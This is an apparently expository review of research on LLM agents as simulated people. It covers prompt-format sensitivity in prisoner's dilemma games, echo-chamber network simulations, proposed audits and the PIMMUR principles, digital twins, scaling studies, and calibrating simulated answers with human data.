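The formats also differ slightly in wording. The paragraph's instruction to gain advantage includes the phrase "while staying competitive", whereas the list has a separate item, "Stay strategic and competitive". But GPT-5.2 agents given the table, which has almost the same words as the list, cooperated about 97% of the time, so wording can hardly explain the gap between the list and the table. On Gemini, the list and the table both reduced cooperation by about 36 points, so their shared wording may matter more there than the layout.

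The other changes had smaller effects on GPT-5.2. Describing defection as exploiting the other person raised cooperation by 19 points, and changing the layout of the record shifted it by at most 6 points.

### How interaction changes a small difference

Small differences between agents can grow when the agents respond to each other's choices. Suppose an agent cooperates until its partner defects and then defects for the rest of the game, but also has a small chance of defecting unprovoked in any round. If that chance is 1%, two such agents cooperate about 91% of the time over ten rounds. If it is 10%, they cooperate about 45% of the time, because one unprovoked defection permanently ends cooperation. Against a partner that always cooperates, these agents would cooperate 99% and 90% of the time, a gap of 9 percentage points instead of 46.

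Ye and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing two settings. In one, the agent played against four simple programs, such as one that always defects and one that copies the agent's last move. In the other, it played against an agent with the same persona. The table shows how much the format changed cooperation in each setting, in percentage points, with the results for the four programs averaged.

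| Model | Paragraph or list: against programs | Paragraph or list: against an agent | Paragraph or table: against programs | Paragraph or table: against an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27 | 75 | 59 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32 | 78 | 43 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 36 | 7 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 8 |

Interaction between agents can therefore hide differences between formats as well as enlarge them. GPT-5.2 agents given the paragraph behaved very differently from those given the table when facing the programs, but almost identically when facing agents like themselves. Testing one agent at a time would not have predicted which formats mattered when two agents interacted.

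The comparison has a flaw, though, because the prompt described the opponent differently in the two settings. It described a program as following a fixed policy, and another agent as a model "with the same prompt framing". An agent might decide to cooperate before the first move because it expects a copy of itself to do the same. Some of the difference between the settings may therefore come from the description rather than from ten rounds of mutual response. Giving both groups the same description of the opponent would separate these two effects.

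### An echo chamber with adjustable settings

Both studies also simulated a social network of 100 agents who discussed whether governments should regulate advanced AI more strictly. Over 15 rounds, active agents saw recent posts from their neighbours and could post, repost, reply or stay silent. The agents' opinions never changed, so an echo chamber here means only that agents interact mostly with their own side.

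In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims*, the share of reposts and replies that stayed within a side on GPT-5.2 was 46% when few like-minded agents were neighbours and 54% when more were. The paper treats 50% as the dividing line and concludes that the echo chamber appears only in some networks. But the agents had three possible sides (for, against and neutral), so the share expected by chance is below half. The paper's other measure, assortativity, makes it possible to work out that share:

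assortativity = (observed share − chance share) / (1 − chance share)

For the first network, assortativity was 0.142 and the observed share was 0.462, so the share expected by chance was about 0.37. By that standard, even this network had a mild echo chamber.

The two studies also differ on which settings matter for GPT-5.2, so the earlier robustness check did not replicate. In May, doubling the feed from five posts to ten raised assortativity by 0.030, and more frequent agent activity had no significant effect. In October, more frequent activity raised it by 0.068 and the longer feed by only 0.001. The follow-up used a stricter statistical correction, but that cannot explain why the estimated effect of the feed almost disappeared.

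The October study also changed the persona format from a list to a paragraph. GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action in 99.7% of matched decisions, but the same target in only 55.1%. Some of that disagreement would probably occur between two runs of an identical prompt. The change in the network is harder to attribute to such variation, since assortativity fell by 0.194, almost three times the effect of more frequent activity. With Claude Haiku 4.5, assortativity hardly changed.

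### The proposed audit

The researchers propose that anybody who draws a claim from a simulation should first put it through five steps:

1. State the claim, its purpose and the feature of the result that has to survive, such as the direction of an effect.
2. List the choices that might affect it. For each one, decide whether it changes the simulated world or only the way the prompt presents that world, and whether it corresponds to anything in real life.
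3. Before looking at the results, fix the alternatives, the models, the number of runs and the amount of change that the claim can tolerate.
4. Report how much each change altered the result, and with what uncertainty.
5. Restrict the claim to what survived.

The audit's second step determines how to interpret the rest. If a result depends on something that also varies among people, such as how many of their friends agree with them, the claim may hold only under those conditions, and the verdict is "scope-limited". If the result depends on something with no human counterpart, such as bullet points, the verdict is "implementation-sensitive". The other verdicts are "robust" and "inconclusive". Exploratory work needs only a light audit, explanations need a stronger one, and policy advice needs the strongest.

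The claim that agents cooperate stably in the prisoner's dilemma is implementation-sensitive for GPT-5.2, which seems right. The classification is less clear for the presence of an echo chamber. The May study called it scope-limited, while Ye and colleagues called it inconclusive because nobody had specified how much same-side interaction counts as an echo chamber. The third step is meant to prevent this problem.

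Whether a design choice has a real-life counterpart is also open to dispute. The researchers class feed length and activity frequency as implementation details, yet real platforms show different amounts of content and people log in at different rates. Someone who wants to protect a claim could reclassify a detail that undermines it as a social condition, and so narrow the claim's scope instead of abandoning it.

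The number of runs required also limits the audit. The researchers list 13 categories of choices. Testing one alternative in each, with 30 runs per version, takes 420 runs per model, but testing every combination takes 245,760. They advise concentrating on the choices closest to the claim and reporting which ones remain untested. That is sensible, but influential choices can be hard to identify in advance, and few people would have guessed that a table and a list differ by 74 points.

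### The PIMMUR principles

*The PIMMUR Principles* deals more directly with results that researchers build in. The name stands for six requirements:

- Profile: agents have different traits, not just different names.
- Interaction: they respond to what other agents say or do, and not to a summary that the researcher wrote.
- Memory: they carry something forward from earlier rounds.
- Minimal control: the prompt gives the information the task needs without prescribing the behaviour under study.
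- Unawareness: the model can't identify the experiment from its instructions.
- Realism: claims about people rest on data about people, and not on agreement with another model.

The January 2026 version of the paper covers far fewer studies than the 576 in the audit described earlier. The researchers selected 42 and excluded eight whose materials they could not obtain. Two researchers independently judged whether each remaining study met each principle, then settled their disagreements. For the unawareness principle, they showed each study's instructions to five language models and recorded a violation if at least three could name the phenomenon and explain how it works.

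The paper reports that 90.7% of the studies broke at least one principle, although its own counts give 91.2% (31 of 34). Either figure could describe a literature that meets two thirds of the requirements. If every study had a 67% chance of meeting each principle, independently of the others, about 91% would break at least one. The figure also doesn't distinguish a trivial lapse from one that invalidates the finding.

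Some of the principles are also disputable as general requirements. Schelling's households have no memory, for example, and this does not weaken his model. The paper accepts that such simplified models are useful and applies its standard only when researchers claim to reproduce, predict or explain real human groups. The unawareness requirement has the same problem as the tests for leakage, since a model may recognise an experiment without acting on that knowledge. The realism requirement can also be easy to meet. One of the three compliant studies is the 2023 simulation by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, which Ye and colleagues cite as an example of checking whether agents behave plausibly, and plausible behaviour is much weaker evidence than a match with human data.

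### What happened in the reruns

The PIMMUR researchers reran five published experiments under their principles. When they removed the instruction to show confirmation bias from the fake news simulation, the agents' behaviour still reflected the model's training rather than neutral human behaviour. The agents often asked for "independent verification", and in nearly all the runs with false scientific claims, every agent disbelieved the story within five rounds.

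In a message-passing game, the original prompt told agents to be as accurate as possible. Messages lost their meaning faster without that instruction. But if people in a comparable experiment also received it, removing it from the simulation would make the comparison worse.

The result of the test of Heider's balance theory changed with the design. Three agents decide how they feel about one another, and the group is balanced if all three are friends, all three are enemies, or two friends share an enemy. In the original design, 60.7% of the groups were balanced. This fell to 34.4% in a rerun where the agents had distinct personalities and had to infer everyone's relationships from a group conversation instead of reading them in a list. When the researchers made each change separately, adding personalities lowered the share by 14 percentage points, and replacing the list with a conversation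 lowered it by 26.

The researchers attribute the drop mainly to the agents no longer recognising the theory. But hiding the list also removed information the theory requires, because somebody who doesn't know that two acquaintances are enemies can't take sides. A cleaner test would keep the relationships visible and disguise the theory. The remaining 34.4% is also ambiguous. A group of three has six feelings, one in each direction between each pair. If each were positive or negative at random, and balance required every feeling to be mutual, only 5 of the 64 combinations, or 8%, would be balanced. But agents that were friendly 84% of the time, without seeking balance, would produce about 35% balanced groups, mostly groups of three friends.

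In the experiment on herd behaviour, the original prompt gave one agent the number of others who had chosen each answer. Agents changed their answers much less often when they had to work out the majority view from a discussion. People might do the same, since it is hard to follow a majority without knowing its view.

The fifth experiment, which simulated the growth of a network, turned out differently. Newcomers originally chose friends from a list of names and friend counts. The theory is that popular people attract more friends because they are popular. In the rerun, newcomers talked to each member and saw only a one-sentence impression of each, without friend counts. The resulting network came closer to the pattern on Twitter, where a few users have very many connections. The paper presents this as an improvement. But if newcomers couldn't see who was popular, popularity probably wasn't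 what attracted them, and some members may just have had more appealing personalities. The better match may therefore come from a different process than the one in the theory, a problem that validating causes is meant to detect.

Together, the reruns show that the original designs strongly affected the results. They are weaker evidence that the replacement designs can be trusted, because most of the reruns had no human group for comparison.

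### Disagreement on request

Researchers have used prompts to produce confirmation bias since at least 2023, when Chuang, Goyal and colleagues published *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*. Ten agents running on GPT-3.5 discussed 15 claims that are generally accepted as true or false, such as the false claim that global warming is a conspiracy. At each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet and another reacted to it. A second language model scored the reaction from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement).

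The agents' opinions were initially spread evenly over the scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.49. When the claim was false, the average fell to −1.33 and the standard deviation to 0.60, so most agents ended up rejecting it. On global warming, agents that answered the question repeatedly without any conversation moved in the same direction. This was an early sign of drift towards the model's default view, and it made the agents poor stand-ins for people who reject climate science.

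Chuang and colleagues then told the agents to favour information that supported their beliefs. Under the strong version of this instruction, agents would believe only such information and "completely dismiss" anything that contradicted it. The final standard deviation of opinions rose to 1.24 for false claims and 1.52 for true ones, and to 1.33 and 1.65 with a different kind of memory. Chuang and colleagues describe this as fragmentation of opinion.

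Opinions were more varied than without the instruction. But the starting value was 1.49, so in most conditions the agents had roughly kept their assigned disagreement, and for false claims they had still moved somewhat closer together. An agent that obeys an order to dismiss contrary information will keep its opinion almost by definition. The experiment shows that GPT-3.5 could follow such an order fairly well, but it can't show that confirmation bias divides real societies, or even simulated ones that start out united.

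A simulation can legitimately include a psychological assumption, as Schelling's did. His result was informative because the city became far more divided than the mild preference in his rule required. A comparable result here would be agents with similar opinions and a weak bias splitting into hostile camps. The opinions of agents given the weak instruction instead converged, though less than before.

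Chuang and colleagues support their finding by noting that mathematical models of opinion also produce fragmentation when they include confirmation bias. In one such model, by Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause, each person adopts the average of all opinions within a certain distance of their own. Four people with opinions 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1 all move to 0.5 if they listen to everyone. If they instead ignore opinions more than 0.3 away, they form two groups, at 0.1 and 0.9, and stay there.

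LLM agents told to ignore opposing views may behave like a mathematical model of opinion that makes the same assumption, but this agreement isn't evidence about people, because neither has been compared with a human group. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Ju, Williams and colleagues, 2024) instead used mathematical models of opinion as a reference to measure how closely LLM agents followed the behaviour that the prompts were meant to produce. Some prompts came close, but the results also changed with minor rewording and even with whitespace. Such a comparison can show that agents aren't following their instructions, but it can't show whether the instructions describe people.

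### Whether people are just as sensitive

A defender of these simulations can reply that people also respond to wording. Small changes to a poll question can alter the answers, and human players might well cooperate more if the instructions call defection "exploitation". On this view, an agent that ignored wording would be less like a person.

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims* answers that every empirical method is sensitive to something and that other fields have developed procedures for handling it. That is a good argument for audits, but it doesn't show whether the agents' sensitivity resembles that of humans. The two robustness studies can't show this either, because neither included human players.

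A direct comparison would be fairly simple. Researchers would randomly assign pairs of people to the paragraph, the list or the table, have them play the same ten rounds for money, and do the same with moral and neutral descriptions of the game. The quantity to compare is the effect of each change:

excess sensitivity = (change in agents' cooperation) − (change in people's cooperation)

About 190 pairs per version would be enough to estimate the human effect to within 10 points, even if pairs differed as much as possible. If people given the list also cooperated 75 points less, the agents' reaction would be a discovery about human behaviour. If people reacted to the moral wording but ignored the layout, the agents' response to bullet points would be an artefact, but their 19-point response to the moral wording might still be realistic. The comparison would have to test each change separately,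 because agents could match people on one and not on another.

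## What accurate predictions do and do not justify

Despite the faults described in earlier sections, simulated people sometimes predict real people's answers well, and this is the best argument for using them. How strongly it supports a claim depends on the claim and on what the simulation predicted correctly.

### The case for simulation

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers can already use simulated people cautiously in pilot and exploratory studies. GPT-4's forecasts of treatment effects suggest that models can predict a fair amount of human behaviour. A pilot study is meant to find ideas worth testing, so missing a good one can be worse than briefly pursuing a bad one. Most researchers have also tried only a few of the methods that could make simulations more accurate.

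Suppose a charity has 100 draft appeals, of which 10 would raise donations. If a simulation selects 80% of the good appeals and 40% of the useless ones, the charity has 44 left to test on people, including eight of the ten good ones, and saves more than half of its testing costs. This helps only if the simulation selects good appeals at a higher rate than useless ones. At the highest rates that Hullman and colleagues report, it would select 81% of the good appeals and 83% of the useless ones. The charity would then still test 83 appeals and do no better than if it had picked them at random.

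Jessica Hullman, in *Validating language models as study participants*, adds that many behavioural studies look for small effects, and even a slight bias in the simulated answers can hide a real effect or create a false one. She suggests a use that does not depend on faithful agents. Before an experiment, a researcher can use a model to generate many different data sets the experiment might produce, and check whether the planned sample and analysis would be adequate for them.

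For wider use, Anthis and colleagues list five obstacles, all of which they consider tractable:

- Agents' answers vary too little.
- Agents misrepresent particular groups.
- Agents are too eager to please.
- They may reach human-like answers by processes unlike those of humans.
- They may fail in settings that researchers have not yet studied.

Some of the proposed remedies are concrete. For example, to reduce a model's eagerness to please, researchers can ask it to predict an answer as an expert would, instead of playing the person. This is consistent with REFLEX, where models predicted the effects of a change much better than their agents acted them out. The remedies for the last two obstacles are vaguer. Anthis and colleagues recommend richer descriptions of people, repeated evaluation, and reassessment as models and the tools for inspecting them improve. These two obstacles matter most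 to researchers who want to explain behaviour or study something new.

### What a score of 85% means

The best-known success is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on current issues. The researchers put each transcript into a prompt and had a model answer 177 questions from the General Social Survey as that person. The participants answered the same questions themselves, then again two weeks later.

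Press reports and company pitches often quote the resulting score of 85%, but it does not mean that the agents were right 85% of the time. It is a ratio:

normalised accuracy = agents' accuracy / people's own consistency = 68.85% / 81.25% ≈ 0.85

The agents chose the person's original answer about 69% of the time, and the people themselves chose it again about 81% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a score of about 0.85. This adjustment is reasonable, since an agent can hardly be expected to predict answers that the person would change within two weeks. Agents that knew only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, so the interview added about 11 correct answers in every hundred.

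In a November 2026 revision, Park and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and gave some agents both the person's interview and their answers to other survey questions. In a test on 200 participants, these agents matched the person 73% of the time and matched an agent that knew nothing about the person 64% of the time. Agents given only demographic details matched the person 61% of the time and the uninformed agent 75% of the time. Detailed information about a person can therefore make an agent answer more like that person than like a generic respondent.

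Part of the improvement comes from answers that the interviews state or imply. The interviews state the answer to about one survey question in ten and give a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For instance, somebody who mentions studying full time probably has no workplace supervisor. This is legitimate, but it helps only if the interview touches on the subject of the new question.

The same agents did much worse on other tasks. In five economic games played for real money, none of the prompted simulations predicted people's choices meaningfully better than guessing the average choice for everyone. In five experiments, the best-informed agents overestimated the effects by a median factor of 4.9, and agents with only demographic details by a factor of 8.2. The number of participants an experiment needs falls with the square of the expected effect, so a researcher who planned for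 an effect 4.9 times too large would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people required.

Park and colleagues write that their findings do not establish that simulated observations can replace human ones. This caution is more notable because three of them have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour.

### Whether larger models will close the gap

*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) uses three tasks to test the possible reply that these faults are limited to today's models. Models had to predict how demographic groups in 17 countries and territories answered the World Values Survey, what participants in psychological experiments would choose next, and how members of a long-running American panel would answer in 2019, from their earlier answers, going back to 1986.

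Ziems and colleagues first tested 85 small models that had the same design and training text but were trained with different amounts of computing power. Errors fell steadily as computing power rose on all three tasks, and computing power explained 85–97% of the differences in error between models. None of these models was trained specifically to simulate people, so they seem to have learned the skill from ordinary text.

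Across 35 open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters, a model's general ability explained 60% of the differences in error for Canada but only 6% for Pakistan. The link between ability and error was strongest for places whose cities appear often in web text. On the American panel, the best model was right 65% of the time. Gaining five more percentage points would take over 1,000 times as much computing power, and the trend levels off at about 77%.

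About a third of the psychological tasks are unlikely to improve through scale alone. They include choices about risk and games in which the reward from one option gives a clue about another. After Ziems and colleagues trained several models further on the human data, larger models still did no better than smaller ones on four of the five tasks that scale had helped least.

One of their projections is too optimistic. They estimate that 83 times as much computing power could bring the error for Myanmar, their worst case, close to zero. The law they fit is a power law:

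log(error) ≈ α + β × log(computing power)

Under such a law, each doubling of computing power shrinks the error by the same proportion, so the error never reaches zero. If β is −0.25, the slope reported for Myanmar, 83 times the computing power would cut the error to about a third of its original size.

The study also covers only multiple-choice answers from single agents, and it tests only base models, which have not had the further training that turns them into assistants. Most social simulations use models that have had this training, which tends to narrow the range of their answers. That narrowing may be why the most capable model that Bang and colleagues tested exaggerated party differences the most. Park and colleagues saw a similar pattern across two generations of model. Given only demographic descriptions, Claude Opus 5.5's answers varied 0.70 times as much as people's, while the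 older GPT-4o's showed little narrowing.

### Right on average, wrong in the detail

An accurate average can hide several errors. In the invented example below, 400 people rate a new bus lane from 0 to 10. Half live in the city and half in the country, and half of each group has read a leaflet about the lane. This makes four categories of 100 people, and for simplicity, everyone within a category gives the same rating.

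| | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| City, no leaflet | 7 | 6 |
| City, leaflet | 7 | 6 |
| Country, no leaflet | 3 | 6 |
| Country, leaflet | 5 | 4 |
| Average of all ratings | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Standard deviation | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| City average minus country average | 3 | 1 |
| Effect of the leaflet | +1 | −1 |

The simulation gets the average exactly right, so a council that checked only the average would miss three errors: the simulation halves the variation, shrinks the gap between city and country to a third of its real size, and predicts that a helpful leaflet will do harm.

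Political scientists documented errors of this kind in 2023, when they had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo rate social groups from 0 to 100 as if it were each of 7,530 respondents to the American National Election Studies. The average ratings looked reasonable. The researchers then ran regressions, which estimate how ratings vary with each trait, such as age or party, with the other traits held constant. Of the coefficients, 48% differed significantly from those in the human data, and 32% of these, or about 15% of all coefficients, had the opposite sign.

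Newer models still make subgroup errors. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. When the models answered as members of a particular group, they were less accurate than simply using the survey's overall average for every group. They were least accurate for people with little education, low incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

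Ratto found that models exaggerate group differences on some topics and shrink them on others, so a researcher cannot correct for this by a fixed amount. The models also rarely get right which groups differ most. The results for Canada also depend heavily on the measure. Ziems and colleagues expect simulation there to become cheaper and more reliable than surveys before long, because errors in base models are falling.

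### Digital twins and their family resemblance

A digital twin is an agent that imitates a specific person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions on personality, economic preferences, reasoning and other subjects. They then invited the same people to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, from sharing news articles to applying for jobs, and 1,784 people took part.

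The accuracy measure divides the average error by the scale's range and subtracts the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The correlation shows whether people with higher scores also have twins with higher scores.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
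| None about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographic details | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is less impressive given that random answers score 0.629. Adding the hundreds of extra answers to the demographic version barely improved its accuracy, and the difference was not statistically significant. The correlation did improve, which can happen without a gain in accuracy. For example, if two people answer 2 and 4, twins that answer 3 and 5 are no closer on average than twins that both answer 3, but they put the two people in the right order.

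Correlations from different studies also need to be compared carefully. In 2024, Park and colleagues calculated theirs across questions for each person, which gives much higher figures than calculating them across people for each question. If everybody likes holidays more than dental appointments, a single generic agent's answers will correlate well with every person's across those questions, even though they don't reflect any differences between people.

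Peng and colleagues group the twins' errors into five distortions:

- Too little individuality. The answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and the twins were closer to a model that knew nothing about the person than to the person.
- Stereotyping. They were closer still to agents that had only the demographic details.
- Uneven representation. Accuracy was higher for people with more education, higher incomes or moderate politics.
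- Ideological bias. Twins trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, and were more accepting of algorithms in hiring.
- Excessive rationality. They knew facts that people did not, and avoided some common errors of judgement.

On average, the twins' mean answer was 0.35 standard deviations from the human mean. Peng and colleagues estimate that this is about as precise as asking ten real people, which costs little. Running more twins would not help, because they all share the same bias.

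In the twins' defence, people are hard to predict. Even a conventional statistical model trained on 650 real answers to the same question reached a correlation below 0.29. The twins did as well on correlation as such a model trained on about 180 real answers, without being given any. That could make them useful for identifying which customers are more likely to respond to an offer, but much less useful for estimating how many will.

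Better information can also reduce the distortions. Across the eight that Park and colleagues measured, combining interviews with survey answers closed a median of 53.5% of the gap between demographic agents and people. Excessive rationality in the economic games did not improve, and none of the other seven disappeared. Park and colleagues mostly predicted answers to a long-established survey from related material, while Peng and colleagues asked about many things that were new to the twins.

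### Old questions and new ones

The twins' study also found a difference between familiar and new questions. People tend to stay with the default option, and psychologists have published a great deal about this tendency. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic version of the experiment, but none in a new version where people did show it. Peng and colleagues think leakage probably explains the result.

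*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024, later published in *PNAS*) uses a little-known game for the same reason. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 more. Somebody who expects the other to ask for 20 should therefore ask for 19, somebody who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. People typically choose 17, which takes three steps of this reasoning.

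Gao and colleagues ran the game 1,000 times on each of eight models. Most models nearly always chose 19 or 20, and none reproduced the spread of human choices. Giving the models personas based on 143 real people did not help. In 75–100% of attempts, the models could recite the rules of a famous game that tests the same kind of reasoning, but they could almost never recite the rules of the game Gao and colleagues used. Earlier researchers had found that models reason at least as deeply as people in the famous game.

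Only one attempt by Gao and colleagues produced a distribution statistically indistinguishable from the human one. For that attempt, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on the published human answers, so it had already been trained on the result it was supposed to predict. The models are from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do better, partly because their training data may include more recent text about the game. The experiment still shows that success in one game can fail to carry over to a very similar one.

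Opinion polls show the same pattern. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, tested simulated respondents for Verasight, a survey firm with a commercial interest in human respondents. The simulation came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress, but it missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions.

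A good record on past questions supports a new prediction only if the new question resembles the past ones in whatever makes the model succeed or fail. If researchers drew both at random from the same large pool, the past error rate would be a fair guide. In practice, they usually validate on well-known questions because those have human answers, and then want to simulate questions that have none.

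Without that assumption about sampling, according to Hullman, a researcher would need to show that the material did not leak into the model's training data and that the simulated answers satisfy the same statistical conditions that the analysis requires of human answers. A simulation can get the overall average right and still fail the second requirement. Suppose it overestimates support for a policy by 5 points among Democrats and underestimates it by 5 points among Republicans. If the groups are the same size, the errors cancel in the average, but the gap between the parties is wrong by 10 points.

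### Correcting simulated answers with human ones

Statistical calibration avoids such assumptions, because researchers also ask some real people the same question. One version, prediction-powered inference, uses three averages. H is the average answer in a human sample, A is the average answer of agents playing those same people, and B is the average answer of agents playing a much larger group from the same population. The corrected estimate is

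H + λ × (B − A)

where λ is a weight that the researcher calculates from the data. Suppose 52% of 200 people support a policy, 60% of their agents do, and so do 63% of agents playing 10,000 others. With λ at 1, the estimate is 55%. The agents overstated support by 8 points among the people whose answers are known, so the method takes 8 points off the larger simulated figure. If the agents track individuals poorly, λ will be close to 0 and the estimate will stay near the human 52%.

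How much this helps depends on r, the correlation between people's answers and those of their agents. With the best weight and a very large simulated group, n human answers are as precise as

n / (1 − r²)

human answers would be without the simulation. At the twins' average correlation of 0.20, 1,000 people count as about 1,040. Doubling the value of the human sample would take a correlation of about 0.71. Hullman reports gains of up to about 15% so far, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.36. She attributes the small gains partly to the noise in human behaviour, which limits how well any model can predict it.

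The correction removes the agents' bias only if the human sample represents the population the claim is about, since the method treats H as the truth apart from random error. The model and prompts must also be the same for both groups of agents. The researcher must also correct the quantity of interest itself, because correcting an average does not correct the difference between two groups or the effect of a leaflet. The method cannot be used for a question that nobody has put to people, because there is no H.

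### Limiting claims or agreeing on tests

Most published simulations lack such a correction, and critics disagree about what to do in the meantime. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* recommends that when agents vary too little, researchers should limit themselves to qualitative patterns in the whole group, such as whether a population splits into camps. Most of the 21 studies it reviewed compared their results with human data, but fewer than half examined variation among agents. Most of those that did reported less variation than among people.

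This limit is sensible for some questions. Schelling's neighbourhoods, for example, divide even when all households follow the same rule. But group patterns can themselves depend on variation, as noted in the same paper. In an example from Mark Granovetter, each of 100 people joins a riot once a certain number of others have. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and eventually all 100 riot. If everyone instead had the average threshold of 49.5, nobody would start. A simulation with the right average but no variation would therefore get even the qualitative pattern wrong, so restricting claims in this way is safe only if the pattern does not depend on the missing variation.

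*Time to Close The Validation Gap* calls instead for shared benchmarks, open data and evaluation procedures that other researchers can repeat. Work on digital twins has moved in this direction. Peng and colleagues published their data, and Park and colleagues then tested new agents for several of the same distortions. Shared tests would make it harder for researchers to choose a measure that favors their own simulation. But the tests would become outdated quickly, as later models may train on the answers, and a simulation that passes them could still fail on a new question.

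Repeatable results don't show that a simulation matches people either. *Consistently Wrong* (2026), a post on the German research group blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, summarises a study by Steffen Jahn and co-authors that repeated a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves with both people and language models. The simulated samples became good at reproducing their own earlier results, but not equally good at reproducing people's.

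Where human data are scarce, researchers can still rule out bad simulations with little effort. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) check whether simulated answers are logically consistent and whether they fit what experts expect. None of the nine models they tested fully passed. Passing would not prove much, because a simulation could do well on the second check just by repeating what experts expect.

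### What each kind of claim needs

The evidence has to concern the same quantity as the claim. The table sets out what that means for five common kinds.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | A record of forecasts on similar questions, made before the outcome, that beats a simple rule | A match with results already in print |
| Average | Answers to the same question from a representative human sample, to correct the simulated figure | Accurate averages on other questions |
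| Difference between groups | Enough human answers in each group to estimate the error there | An accurate overall average |
| Causal effect | An experiment with people, or another design that isolates the cause, perhaps with simulated data to add precision | The right direction, or a high correlation across past experiments |
| Mechanism | Changes that would have different results under rival explanations, tested on people as well as agents | The right outcome, however exact |

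A forecast's accuracy should be compared with that of a simple rule. Presidential approval usually moves slowly, so repeating last month's poll figure might also have come within about two points.

Simulation is often most tempting for claims about small groups. A survey of 1,000 people will include only about 50 from a group that makes up 5% of the population, and the margin of error for a percentage among 50 people can be as much as 14 points either way. If simulated answers had a correlation of 0.20 with real ones, adding an unlimited number of simulated members and correcting for their bias would reduce that margin to about 13.6 points.
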